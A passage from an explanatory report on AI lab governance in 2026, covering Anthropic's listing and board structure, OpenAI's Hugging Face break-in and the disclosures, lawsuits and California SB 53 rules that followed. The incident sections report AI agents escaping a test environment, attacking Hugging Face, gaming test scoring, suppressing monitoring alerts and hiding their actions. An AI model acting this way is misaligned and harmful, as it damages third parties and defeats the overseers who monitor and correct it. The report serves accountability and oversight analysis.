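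The founders and employees therefore probably have an emergency power over the trust, but they cannot use it to reverse each decision they dislike. Even if they never use it, the trustees might hesitate to dismiss a popular chief executive if the staff could respond by abolishing their role. The effect depends on how large a majority is required and how quickly a vote could take place. If the vote took months, the trust's directors could dismiss Amodei and appoint a successor before anyone could stop them.

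### The safety committee and the nominating committee

Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee. At the time of the S-1, its members were Narasimhan and Liddell. Both were elected by the trust and neither works for the company, so the committee is formally more independent of management than one that included a founder. But it has only two members, and Narasimhan also runs one of the world's largest drug companies. Like OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, it depends on staff or outside experts to check managers' claims.

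Anthropic's directors also apply a looser legal test than the mission-only rule for OpenAI's safety decisions. They must balance the mission against other interests, including shareholders', so they can lawfully consider the revenue lost by delaying a model.

*Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) suggests that investors test whether the authority to pause a release would survive a missed revenue target. They cannot test this in advance. The best evidence would be a case where Anthropic missed a target because someone delayed a model, with a record of who made the decision.

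Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to choose or recommend the candidates for a company's board. Anthropic is exempt because it is a "controlled company", one in which a single holder, here the trust, has most of the votes for directors. It has used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei, the chief executive's sister, on its nominating committee. The committee has no power over whom the trust elects, so the effect on the board may be small. At many companies, however, the nominating committee also recommends which directors serve on other committees. If Anthropic's does, she has a say in who oversees safety. Members of the audit committee must still be independent.

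The trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in Anthropic, but the directors they elect can have one. Financial Express reports that a charitable fund set up by Hastings expressed interest in buying up to $300 million of shares in the offering, and that a purchase of $3 million linked to Liddell was also proposed. These were not firm commitments, and Hastings could not take money back out of a charitable fund for himself. Still, a member of the safety committee might own shares that would fall in value if the committee stopped a major release, a possible conflict of interest that few private companies would have made public.

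### What Anthropic tells investors about the cost of safety

A prospectus must include risk factors, which warn of what could reduce the value of the shares. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* quotes Anthropic's warning that its structure could lead to decisions "that may conflict with short, medium or long-term financial interests". The company might delay or abandon a business opportunity because of its public purpose, even if this hurt shareholders in the near term. Anthropic also warns that the interests of the trust and the founders may differ from those of other shareholders, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*.

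These warnings make it harder for investors to complain later that Anthropic hid its intention to put safety first. But a warning that Anthropic may give up revenue for safety doesn't commit it to doing so. Companies write risk factors largely to protect themselves from lawsuits, so they tend to include anything that might happen. In thezvi, Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic plays down both the danger of its technology and its willingness to pay for safety because it wants to look as much like a normal business as possible.

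The financial figures are more useful for judging how much pressure the company is under. The Tech Portal reports that Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, with about $70 billion due within 12 months. At the end of September it had $132 billion in cash and short-term investments, and the offering later brought in about $79 billion more. It could afford to hold back one model for several months, especially since customers would keep paying for the older ones. A pause of several years would be harder to sustain, because Anthropic would still have to pay for computing and its competitors would catch up.

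On the day of the listing, Dario Amodei promised that Anthropic would take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems were safe and under human control. "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," he said, as reported in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Mowshowitz reads the S-1 as more cautious, writing that Anthropic will slow the general pace of AI development only together with the rest of the industry. The two positions are compatible, because a company can delay an unsafe model and still race to build the next one. But investors who bought shares because of Amodei's promise would struggle to show that he had broken it, since Anthropic decides how much time is necessary.

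### The case for the structure, and its critics

At Anthropic, shareholders who want higher profits next quarter cannot vote out directors who delayed a product, and neither can a competitor or government that buys a large number of shares. The seven founders also have to agree among themselves, whereas SpaceX's share structure concentrates power in Elon Musk. A group that has worked together for years is less likely than one person to act on impulse.

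The founders have also stayed. Newmoney's *Οι 240.000 λέξεις της Anthropic που τρομάζουν τους επενδυτές*, a Greek report on the prospectus, notes that Anthropic presents its intact founding team as unusual in the industry and that most of OpenAI's original founders have left. Each Anthropic founder sold about 3.4 million shares, worth some $280 million, in the offering but kept more than 98% of their holding. They have agreed not to sell most of the rest for up to a year. This gives them a reason to care about the company's value but doesn't oblige them to keep working there.

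Critics reply that unity can make it harder for anyone to object. The founders left OpenAI together, hold almost identical stakes and have similar views on AI, and two of them are siblings. If all seven made the same mistake, their votes would not correct it. This leaves the trust as the main outside check, and Mowshowitz thinks it looks more like a body for good corporate governance than for AI safety. Its chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, made his career in global health. Trustees need to recognise when a director has failed to ask the right questions about a model, even if they can't test one themselves.

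The trust also has not shown publicly how it would behave in a conflict. It has elected directors, but there is no public report of it removing one against the founders' wishes. Stokel-Walker asks who gets to say no when safety and profit conflict. Legally, a majority of the board does, and the trust can change that majority. It is still unknown whether the trustees would do so if the seven founders, thousands of employees with shares, and partners with hundreds of billions of dollars in contracts objected.

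Some of the structure has precedents. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares it with Zuckerberg's and Musk's companies and with the New York Times. A family trust has long controlled the election of most of the newspaper's directors, which shows that such an arrangement can last for generations at a publicly traded company. But the newspaper's family members have inherited shares and a family name to protect, while Anthropic's trustees are supposed to have no financial stake.

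### What Anthropic must disclose from now on

Now that its shares trade publicly, Anthropic must normally file a Form 8-K within four business days when a director or certain senior executives leave. Item 5.02 of the form covers all directors, the chief executive, the president, the heads of finance, accounting and operations, and the other "named executive officers", who are usually the company's best-paid executives.

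That list omits some of the people who check the founders' power. No item of the form deals specifically with the trustees, so a trustee could resign in protest without Anthropic announcing it. Christopher Olah's departure would bring Anthropic a step closer to losing the Class F share, but it would require a filing under item 5.02 only if he were a named executive officer.

Every year, Anthropic must also send shareholders a proxy statement before they vote. It has to include:

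- the directors' backgrounds, pay and shareholdings, and which of them are independent
- how many times the board and its main committees met, and any director who missed more than a quarter of their meetings
- the board's role in overseeing risk
- transactions above $120,000 in which a director, an executive, a major shareholder or a close relative of one has a material interest, and how the company reviews such deals

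If OpenAI had been listed, the last item would have made conflicts like Altman's holdings in OpenAI's suppliers public much sooner. The item on risk is less demanding, because a company can satisfy it by explaining that a committee reviews safety and reports to the board, without naming anything the committee changed.

The rules on false statements are strictest for the S-1. If it contained a materially false statement when it took effect, or left out something the rules required, investors who bought the shares can sue without proving that Anthropic meant to deceive them. Directors and the banks that sold the shares can also be liable, unless they can show they checked carefully. For example, if Anthropic had written that its safety committee reviewed every major model, but the committee had never seen two of them, an investor who lost money when this came out could have a claim. A hospital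 that relied on the same sentence when it chose Anthropic's model would have to sue under some other law.

Even investors may face a practical obstacle, because the US Supreme Court held in *Slack v. Pirani* (2023) that they must show they bought shares issued under the faulty registration statement. Investors who bought soon after an offering can often show this because no other shares were on the market. But some Anthropic employees could sell part of their existing holdings from the first day, so an investor who bought on the exchange may be unable to prove that their shares came from the offering.

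False statements made after the listing are also illegal, but an investor then usually has to show that the company knew they were false or was reckless. The Supreme Court decided in *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024) that investors can sue over an omission under the main anti-fraud rule only if it makes another statement misleading. If Anthropic never mentioned an internal safety dispute, its investors might have no case under that rule.

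Listing also makes it easier for shareholders to sue over how Anthropic's directors balance profit and the public purpose, because under Delaware law a $2 million stake in a listed company is enough to sue. At the opening price of $111.50, that was about 18,000 shares, which many investment funds could easily buy.

### No rule requires a succession plan from Anthropic

Anthropic chose to list on Nasdaq, which, like the SEC, does not require a company to have a plan for replacing its chief executive. The New York Stock Exchange requires listed companies to adopt governance guidelines that address succession, including in an emergency, but companies do not have to name a successor or publish the details. Anthropic's shareholders could propose that the board adopt a plan and report on it, but Founder LLC could defeat the proposal with its 50.1%.

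A board may reasonably keep a successor's name secret, because rivals might try to hire that person and others who wanted the job might leave. It could still disclose whether it has an emergency succession plan, which directors review it and how often. A partner who remembers that OpenAI had three chief executives within three days would find this more useful than another page of risk factors.

### What Anthropic can still keep private

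None of these stock-market rules requires Anthropic to publish:

- the minutes of its safety and risk committee
- the trustees' deliberations, including why they chose a director or considered removing one
- how each founder votes within Founder LLC
- how often anyone delayed a model for safety reasons, and for how long
- what managers told the board before it approved a release

An outsider can therefore learn a lot about Anthropic's leadership stability from its filings, but much less about its safety accountability. The S-1 names the two directors on the safety committee. If a model caused serious harm, the public would still need an investigation or a lawsuit to find out what those directors knew. Anthropic publishes other safety records, including its Risk Reports, but stock-market rules do not set their contents.

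### AI laboratories inside larger companies

A listing reveals less about an AI laboratory that is only one part of a larger company. xAI belongs to SpaceX, Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, and Meta has its own AI unit. All three parents are publicly traded, but the rules on departures cover only the parent's directors and top executives. Demis Hassabis runs Google DeepMind, but Alphabet would have to report his resignation on a Form 8-K under item 5.02 only if he sat on its board or was one of the officers that item covers. Anthropic would have to file one whenever its chief executive left.

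Meta reported to the SEC in 2022 that Sheryl Sandberg, its chief operating officer, had decided to leave. Yann LeCun, its chief AI scientist and one of the best-known researchers in the field, announced his departure on social media in November 2025. Meta did not have to report his departure under item 5.02 because he was neither a director nor an executive officer.

Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, went on leave in 2019, and the public learned of it from the press. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, announced on X in August 2025 that he was leaving to start an investment firm that would support AI safety research. Two more co-founders, Tony Wu and Jimmy Ba, left in February 2026, the month SpaceX bought xAI. SpaceX went public in June, but even if it had already been listed, a laboratory co-founder's departure would not automatically have required a filing.

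A parent company can choose to report such a departure, and it may have to if staying silent would make one of its other statements misleading. But a departure that is important for a laboratory may be minor for a parent that also sells advertising or launches rockets. The head of safety at xAI could resign over a dangerous model without much effect on SpaceX's profits. The parent's proxy statement may also devote only a few sentences to AI safety, because its discussion of risk has to cover every part of the business.

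Departures at OpenAI show that what outsiders learn can depend on what people say when they leave. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led its work on controlling AI systems more capable than people, left in May 2024. Leike wrote on X that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, left that September and said she wanted time for her own exploration. If OpenAI had been listed, it might well have had to report Murati's departure to the SEC, but probably not Leike's, even though outsiders learned more about safety from his voluntary post.

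One resignation is weak evidence, since people also leave for money, family or a company of their own. Several departures from the same safety team within a few months mean more, particularly if the people give similar reasons and have nothing to gain by criticising their former employer. Leike joined Anthropic, a competitor, soon after he left OpenAI, so he may have had something to gain. A lack of complaints can also mislead, because former employees may not be free to complain. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it and suggested that they could lose their vested shares if they refused. It then released most of them from those agreements.

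OpenAI's draft S-1 was still secret when Anthropic's shares began trading. If OpenAI goes ahead with an offering, it will have to publish the document under the same 15-day rule. Its partners could then read about Altman's related-party transactions in a document for which OpenAI and its directors are legally liable. They could also check whether the Foundation and its safety committee would keep their powers after the offering.

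## The Hugging Face break-in and the reports that followed

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of a closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Agents are programs that use an AI model to carry out tasks with little human direction. About 700 agents took part, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), and nobody at OpenAI had told them to attack.

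Outsiders learned what OpenAI's staff had known from four sources: the company's own reports, an outside investigation it invited, journalists and a lawsuit. Most of the facts about staff decisions, including several that embarrass OpenAI, come from the company itself.

### Who knew what, and when

| Date (2026) | What happened | Who knew at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team at OpenAI sees an agent reach the internet and use an unauthorised message board | That team |
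| 27 June | OpenAI staff investigate a security alert and advise that stopping the test is not required | On-call staff |
| 5–7 July | OpenAI finds that someone has taken control of an internal system, rebuilds it and restarts its tests | Incident responders and their leaders |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Nobody at OpenAI, by its own account |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces an attack by an AI agent | The public, but not whose agent it was |
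| 19–20 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to connect its agents to the attack | OpenAI and Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible | The public |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes a technical report, and METR and Redwood Research publish a joint one | The public, which gets a dated account of the early warnings |
| 16 September | OpenAI publishes incident-disclosure rules | The public, which also learns of six more incidents |
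| October | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) makes demands as part of an inquiry into AI companies | The FTC and the companies |
| 16 November | California sues OpenAI | The public, which learns that OpenAI has counted more than 80 incidents |

In August, outsiders heard about some of the early activity from OpenAI's talk at Black Hat, a security conference. The fullest account is in the technical report OpenAI published on 26 August. In late May, an OpenAI team saw an agent reach the internet, which it was not supposed to do, and exchange notes with other agents on a message board they had made. OpenAI does not name the team or say where its warning went.

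On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert. Staff traced the alert to a test of hacking skills and found that the agents were using a message board. The on-call staff advised that stopping the test "was not required".

A week later, the agents' activity knocked out an internal system. Responders found signs that someone had gained administrator control of it, so OpenAI rebuilt the system, closed the weaknesses it knew about and resumed testing on 7 July. The attack on Hugging Face began four days later. OpenAI writes that the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board or understand its importance at the time. But one team had seen the board in May, and the on-call staff saw it eight days before the July investigation began.

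Stopping the June test would have given someone a reason to ask what the agents were doing before the tests resumed. It might not have prevented the attack, which came from tests that OpenAI started after 7 July.

OpenAI wrote in its technical report that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response. In a blog post the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), it wrote that they "should have", which comes closer to admitting fault. But the post leaves out the advice of 27 June, the clearest human decision in the record. Someone who read only the post would learn that a team noticed a problem in May, but not that staff looked into it in June and let the test continue. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) fairly summed up the technical report as an account of warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

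### The company's report and the outside report

METR, a nonprofit that assesses AI systems, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, published a joint report on the same day as OpenAI's. METR and Redwood had access to very different information than OpenAI did, and they set out to answer very different questions.

| | OpenAI | METR and Redwood Research |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Its own systems, logs and staff | About 1,300 transcripts of agents' work, the agents' messages, and conversations with nine researchers |
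| Time | More than five weeks after the July alert | Six days on site for three people |
| Dates covered | April to late July | 26 June to 13 July, with almost all the evidence from 7 July or later |
| Subject | The warnings, the attack, the response and planned changes | How the agents behaved and reasoned |
| Control over publication | OpenAI | OpenAI could remove any non-public information, apart from the general scope and terms of the work |

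The outside investigators did not examine the on-call advice of 27 June, although it fell within the dates they covered. They had agreed seven questions with OpenAI, all about the models, their instructions and the test. OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned fixes were out of scope. The investigators saw only one transcript from before OpenAI rebuilt the compromised system. They did not read OpenAI's report before it came out, and their work did not include confirming its claims. Readers therefore have only OpenAI's word for what its staff decided, though they might assume that two reports published together support each other.

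OpenAI also hired CrowdStrike, a security company, to validate key findings. It describes CrowdStrike as one of the experts assisting its outside lawyers, so legal privilege may protect some of the work, as it may with WilmerHale's review.

METR's investigators showed some independence. OpenAI had called looking up solutions online a primary driver of the attack, but the investigators concluded that the agents were mostly trying to find out how the test was scored so that they could cheat the scoring program. The investigators also asked for more evidence. OpenAI had planned for two days on site but invited them back twice after they pointed out gaps in the data. For the last visit, it supplied a much larger set of transcripts. The investigators checked the set against the agents' messages and judged that it covered the great majority of the relevant activity.

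OpenAI still set the terms. It chose the dates to be covered, which excluded the May warnings, and added the question of whether the test itself had contributed to the agents' behaviour. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credit from OpenAI. It says OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions beyond what the text points out. It also acknowledges considering, while writing the report, whether harsh findings would discourage other companies from inviting investigators in. METR stands by its conclusions and deserves credit for disclosing this, but investigators who can work only by invitation have a reason to soften their criticism.

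Three people had six days to review more than a thousand very long transcripts, too many to read themselves, so they had AI agents do most of the reading. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. METR found several errors in the agents' work and could not rule out that the model had misled METR.

According to The Decoder, METR said before signing the agreement that a complete investigation would look for the cause in the model's training and assess whether the developer's fixes were likely to work. This could take weeks or months. METR also saw value in narrower investigations that give the public basic facts sooner, and its work at OpenAI was one of these. Outsiders still got a written report with named authors and published terms, far more than they got from the review of Altman's dismissal.

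### Did any of this reach the board?

OpenAI's account traces the decision of 27 June no higher than the on-call staff. OpenAI does not identify who approved the restart on 7 July, and METR says only that "OpenAI gave approval". After OpenAI understood the scale of the problem in late July, teams across the company reported regularly to its executives.

OpenAI mentions the board only when describing the later investigation and fixes, which it says went through its established safety governance. That includes the Safety Advisory Group, whose members are internal safety leaders who advise management, and the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee (SSC). Outsiders still can't tell whether any director had heard about the agents in May or June.

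One plausible reason the directors might not have heard is that a model nobody plans to release might never come before the SSC for approval, although the committee's authority also covers development. On 21 July, OpenAI described the more capable of the two models as pre-release, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). In August, the company explained that this was a research model that it had never intended to release and that only a few employees used. A partner could ask OpenAI whether the SSC now reviews dangerous internal tests, and how soon the committee is told when one goes wrong.

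In June, staff let the test continue because they saw no need to stop it. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects on-call staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. It is also working out who may stop a test and who may approve restarting it, which suggests that this was unclear before.

OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That may be true, but OpenAI improved some of its monitoring methods using what it learned from this attack, so catching the same attack again is an easy test. More importantly, OpenAI admits that it already had monitors that read models' reasoning and did not run them on these tests. It has not said who made that choice.

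### The episode OpenAI did not disclose

OpenAI made its announcement quickly, on 21 July, one day after it connected its agents to the attack. But Hugging Face had already announced the break-in and reported it to the police, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Hugging Face had also found the address of an OpenAI system in its own investigation, so OpenAI could not have kept its part secret for long.

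By contrast, OpenAI did not disclose an incident in which no victim had complained. In spring 2026, its agents posted to a German wiki for software developers that had been almost unused for years. On 4 September, researchers led by a group called the Nightingale Collective reported finding about 17,000 posts there. OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Reuters reported that OpenAI's leaders had known for weeks, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*.

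OpenAI said it had stayed silent because the episode did not amount to a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain* reports that OpenAI also acknowledged an intrusion into RubyGems, a store of software packages, only after others had made it public.

The European Commission confirmed that it had received a report from OpenAI about the wiki but would not say when, according to Fortune (2026). A regulator may therefore have known before the public did.

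### OpenAI's incident-disclosure rules

On 16 September, OpenAI published the rules it had promised, in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. The rules are voluntary and separate from the incident reports that some laws require. The framework defines misalignment as behaviour that doesn't fit a model's intended goals, instructions or safety limits. This covers more than security breaches, so OpenAI could no longer leave out something like the wiki episode just because nobody had broken into anything.

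Nobody outside OpenAI has a say in whether it investigates or publishes a misalignment case. Any employee can flag a case, and senior safety and alignment leaders then decide whether it needs investigating, according to The Indian Express's *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. Investigators establish what happened, what remains unknown and whether the case affected anyone outside the company. The employee can ask for publication, but technical staff decide, according to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*.

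How quickly OpenAI publishes depends on the case. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* gives these targets:

- six business days if the case needs little further investigation
- 12 business days if it needs a minor technical review
- no fixed date if it is complex, for example because OpenAI may have to notify another company

OpenAI said the Hugging Face break-in would have gone into the last group, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026). The most serious cases are therefore the ones without a deadline. OpenAI has a reasonable argument for this, since publishing too early could expose a victim whose systems were still vulnerable. It could address this risk by promising a short notice within a few days and the details later.

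A published report should explain what happened, what harm it did and how OpenAI discovered it, which would help outsiders compare incidents. But the rules cover model behaviour, and the main questions after the Hugging Face break-in were about people. A report could describe an agent's actions accurately but omit that an employee had seen them a month earlier and decided to carry on.

OpenAI released six reports with the rules and said they covered the previous six months, but the earliest case dated from October 2025, about eleven months before publication. In that case, a model under test could not find a source it needed, so it uploaded a file to the internet and cited that. OpenAI admitted that its earlier disclosures had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal", partly because it had often waited until it could put several cases in one report. It also warned readers not to infer from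 the six cases how often such incidents happen. Without the total number of incidents, outsiders can't tell whether the six are nearly all of them or a small selection.

### How other companies disclosed their incidents

On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured security tests. Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* that the tests went back to April. In September, Reuters reported that Anthropic had disclosed a fourth incident. The longest delay, three months or more, was much longer than OpenAI's over Hugging Face. Its significance depends on when Anthropic found out. Discovering an April incident only in July would suggest poor monitoring but prompt disclosure, while knowing about it in April would suggest good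 monitoring but slow disclosure. OpenAI's news may also have prompted Anthropic to check its own tests.

The Indian Express reports that Meta and Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, also disclosed similar incidents months afterwards. Google's absence from the newspaper's list doesn't show that its tests were safer, because a company that never looks for escaped agents will have nothing to disclose. To compare the companies fairly, outsiders would need to know the dates when each incident happened, when the first employee noticed it and when the company told the people affected. OpenAI's technical report gives all three dates for the Hugging Face incident, which makes OpenAI easier to criticise than companies that have published less.

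For the same reason, a count of disclosed incidents is a poor way to rank companies. A better sign is whether a company discloses something that no victim, journalist or researcher has already found. The six September reports seem to count in OpenAI's favour, although it published them less than two weeks after the wiki episode forced it to promise new rules.

### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

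An official of the FTC, the US consumer-protection agency, confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the agency was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. The agency issued its demands in October. Axios reported that the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed the break-in, so the break-in was probably not the original reason for it. An inquiry into a whole industry is weak evidence against any one company.

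The FTC can require companies to hand over internal documents, including messages that might show who knew about the agents in June. But it generally keeps this material confidential while it investigates, so partners and the public may see none of it unless the agency brings a case or announces a settlement.

### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, went further, serving OpenAI with a subpoena on 30 September and suing the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC on 16 November. He accuses them of breaking the state's Unfair Competition Law, which covers misleading statements to the public, and of creating a public nuisance, meaning a danger to the whole community.

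California Attorney General Bonta claims that the break-in was the predictable result of a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". His other main claim about safety accountability is that OpenAI misled people. He says the company assured the public that it ran experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight, in secure environments that models could not escape. But he alleges that it broke its own internal policies and kept testing when it had evidence that its safeguards were too weak.

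OpenAI's own technical report gives him useful evidence for the second claim. If OpenAI promised constant oversight, it would have to explain why it did not run its reasoning monitors on these tests, and why staff who saw the message board let the June test continue. Much would depend on the exact wording and date of each promise. A general statement that OpenAI monitors its models might be true of most of its work but still mislead someone about its most dangerous tests.

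The claim about culture is harder to prove. The advice of 27 June could have come from pressure to keep research on schedule, or from a tired engineer who misjudged an unfamiliar problem. Emails or messages showing that a manager refused a request for a delay would be much better evidence. Some could become public through discovery, as they did in Musk's case.

Bonta also wrote that OpenAI had recently admitted losing control of its agents "over 80 times during testing". OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), which takes both numbers from the complaint. If OpenAI counted both in the same way, the public did not know about more than 50 incidents until the state sued.

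In a statement quoted in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents". IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out that OpenAI reported these incidents to his office and that nobody has confirmed them as 80 separate cyberattacks. An agent that uploads a harmless file to a public website and one that steals passwords could both count as a loss of control. Outsiders would need the date, severity and victim of each incident to know how worried to be.

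OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit appeared to single out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. He said in Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) that since July the company had, among other steps, published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened safeguards and created the new disclosure rules. He also said OpenAI had engaged constructively with Bonta's office and would continue to do so, but Bonta claims the company stonewalled his subpoenas.

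Pusateri is right that other companies have had similar incidents. That makes it less likely that OpenAI's culture alone explains the break-in, but it does not refute the claim that OpenAI made misleading promises. His reply also raises a problem for regulators, because Bonta relies partly on things OpenAI chose to publish, including a report in October that its agents had suppressed monitoring alerts. If companies' candid reports become evidence in lawsuits while silent companies escape attention, lawyers will advise companies to publish less. A legal duty to report would reduce this problem, because staying silent would also carry a penalty.

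California wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices, return money it obtained improperly and give up any profits from the alleged violations. It also seeks a civil penalty of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the two defendants would together owe $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. The total could be far higher if the court counted a violation for every person who received a misleading promise. An order restricting how OpenAI tests new models would probably matter more to its partners than the fine.

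As of 17 November, no court had ruled on the allegations that OpenAI broke the law or created a public nuisance.

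## California's SB 53 and other laws that require published safety records

California already had a law on safety records when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Before then, companies published safety frameworks voluntarily. The law requires the largest developers to publish one and follow it, or risk a fine. They must also report on new models and serious incidents, although the public sees only some of these reports.

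### Which companies and risks SB 53 covers

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained or started training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. The strictest duties fall on large frontier developers, which together with their affiliates also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. OpenAI and Anthropic both have revenue far above that threshold.

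The law is mainly about catastrophic risk. This means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve at least one of these:

- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- a cyberattack without meaningful human supervision, or an unsupervised act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
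- a model evading the control of its developer or user

Many of the harms that worry ordinary customers fall below this threshold. If a model leaked one hospital's patient records, for example, the hospital would have to rely on other laws.

### What the public sees and what only the state sees

| Record | Who produces it | When | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Large developers | Reviewed yearly; material changes published within 30 days, with reasons | The public |
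| Report on a new model | All frontier developers, with risk assessments from large ones | By the time of release | The public |
| Critical safety incident report | All frontier developers | Within 15 days of discovery | The state |
| Summary of risks from internal use | Large developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets | The state |
| Anonymised summary of incidents | The state | Yearly from 1 January 2027 | The legislature and governor |

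The safety framework must cover ten subjects. The most useful for judging accountability are how the company reviews test results and safeguards before it releases a model or uses it extensively itself, how it uses outside assessors, and what internal governance it uses to make sure staff follow the framework. But the company chooses that governance and doesn't have to name the executive or committee that approves a release.

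The report on a new model can be part of a system card. In the report, a large developer must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and their results, how much outside evaluators were involved, and what else it did to follow its framework. Outsiders can compare these summaries with the framework.

A developer has to publish this report only when it makes a model available to others. The more capable model in the Hugging Face break-in was a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, so OpenAI did not have to publish one. Risks from models like that belong in the confidential summaries sent to California's Office of Emergency Services. Lawmakers considered making this information public but removed it from the bill's public disclosure rules, according to an analysis by the California Legislature.

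Incident reports go to the same office. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must also alert an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The law defines a critical safety incident narrowly. Theft of a model or loss of control over it counts only if someone dies or is hurt. An incident also counts if it causes the kind of harm the law calls catastrophic. Finally, an incident counts if a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

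Nobody has reported any injuries from the Hugging Face break-in, so OpenAI's duty to report it probably depends on the rule about deception. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), an NPR story, reports that OpenAI's agents tried to hide what they had done that summer. That might be deception, but lawyers could dispute whether it showed a higher risk of catastrophe. The public can't find out whether OpenAI filed a report, because these reports are exempt from California's public records law.

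### False statements and fines

Frontier developers must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. Large developers also must not mislead anyone about whether they follow their frameworks. A statement made in good faith is exempt if it was reasonable at the time.

Developers may black out trade secrets and details that could endanger security, but they must describe what they removed and why, as far as they safely can. They must also keep the full version for five years, which could help the attorney general establish whether a company had used a claim of secrecy to hide an embarrassing test result.

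SB 53's fines apply only to large developers and can reach $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Only the attorney general can sue for them. An earlier version of the bill set the maximum at $10 million. Developers can be fined for breaking their own frameworks even if no harm follows, which matters most for the claims against OpenAI.

### GPT-5.3-Codex and the missing safeguards

The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, has accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 with several releases. The group relies on public documents, so other outsiders can check its reasoning.

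Its first claim concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model released on 5 February 2026, five weeks after the law took effect. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines two levels of dangerous capability, "High" and "Critical", and sets out the safeguards a model needs when it reaches High. Models with High cybersecurity risk need special safeguards against misalignment, to stop them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

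OpenAI wrote in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) that it was treating the model as High in cybersecurity, "activating the associated safeguards". Most readers would have taken this to mean all of those safeguards. But on page 29, OpenAI acknowledged that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard, as Gallagher points out in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article on the Midas Project's findings.

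OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was "ambiguous". It said it had meant to require the extra safeguards only for a model that combined High cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. Its tests and its Safety Advisory Group's judgement indicated that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy. The Midas Project answered that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the documents didn't look ambiguous to him.

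OpenAI's explanation would be more convincing if it had clarified the framework before the release, rather than explaining the condition in the system card for the model that benefited from it. OpenAI also treated uncertainty in two different ways. It rated the model High because it could not rule out dangerous hacking skills, but it concluded from indirect tests that the model lacked long-range autonomy. It admitted that it had no definitive way to measure this autonomy.

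SB 53 excuses false statements made in good faith, but it has no similar exception for a company that breaks its own framework. A court would therefore have to decide what the framework required. OpenAI could still win if the judge accepted the company's reading of it.

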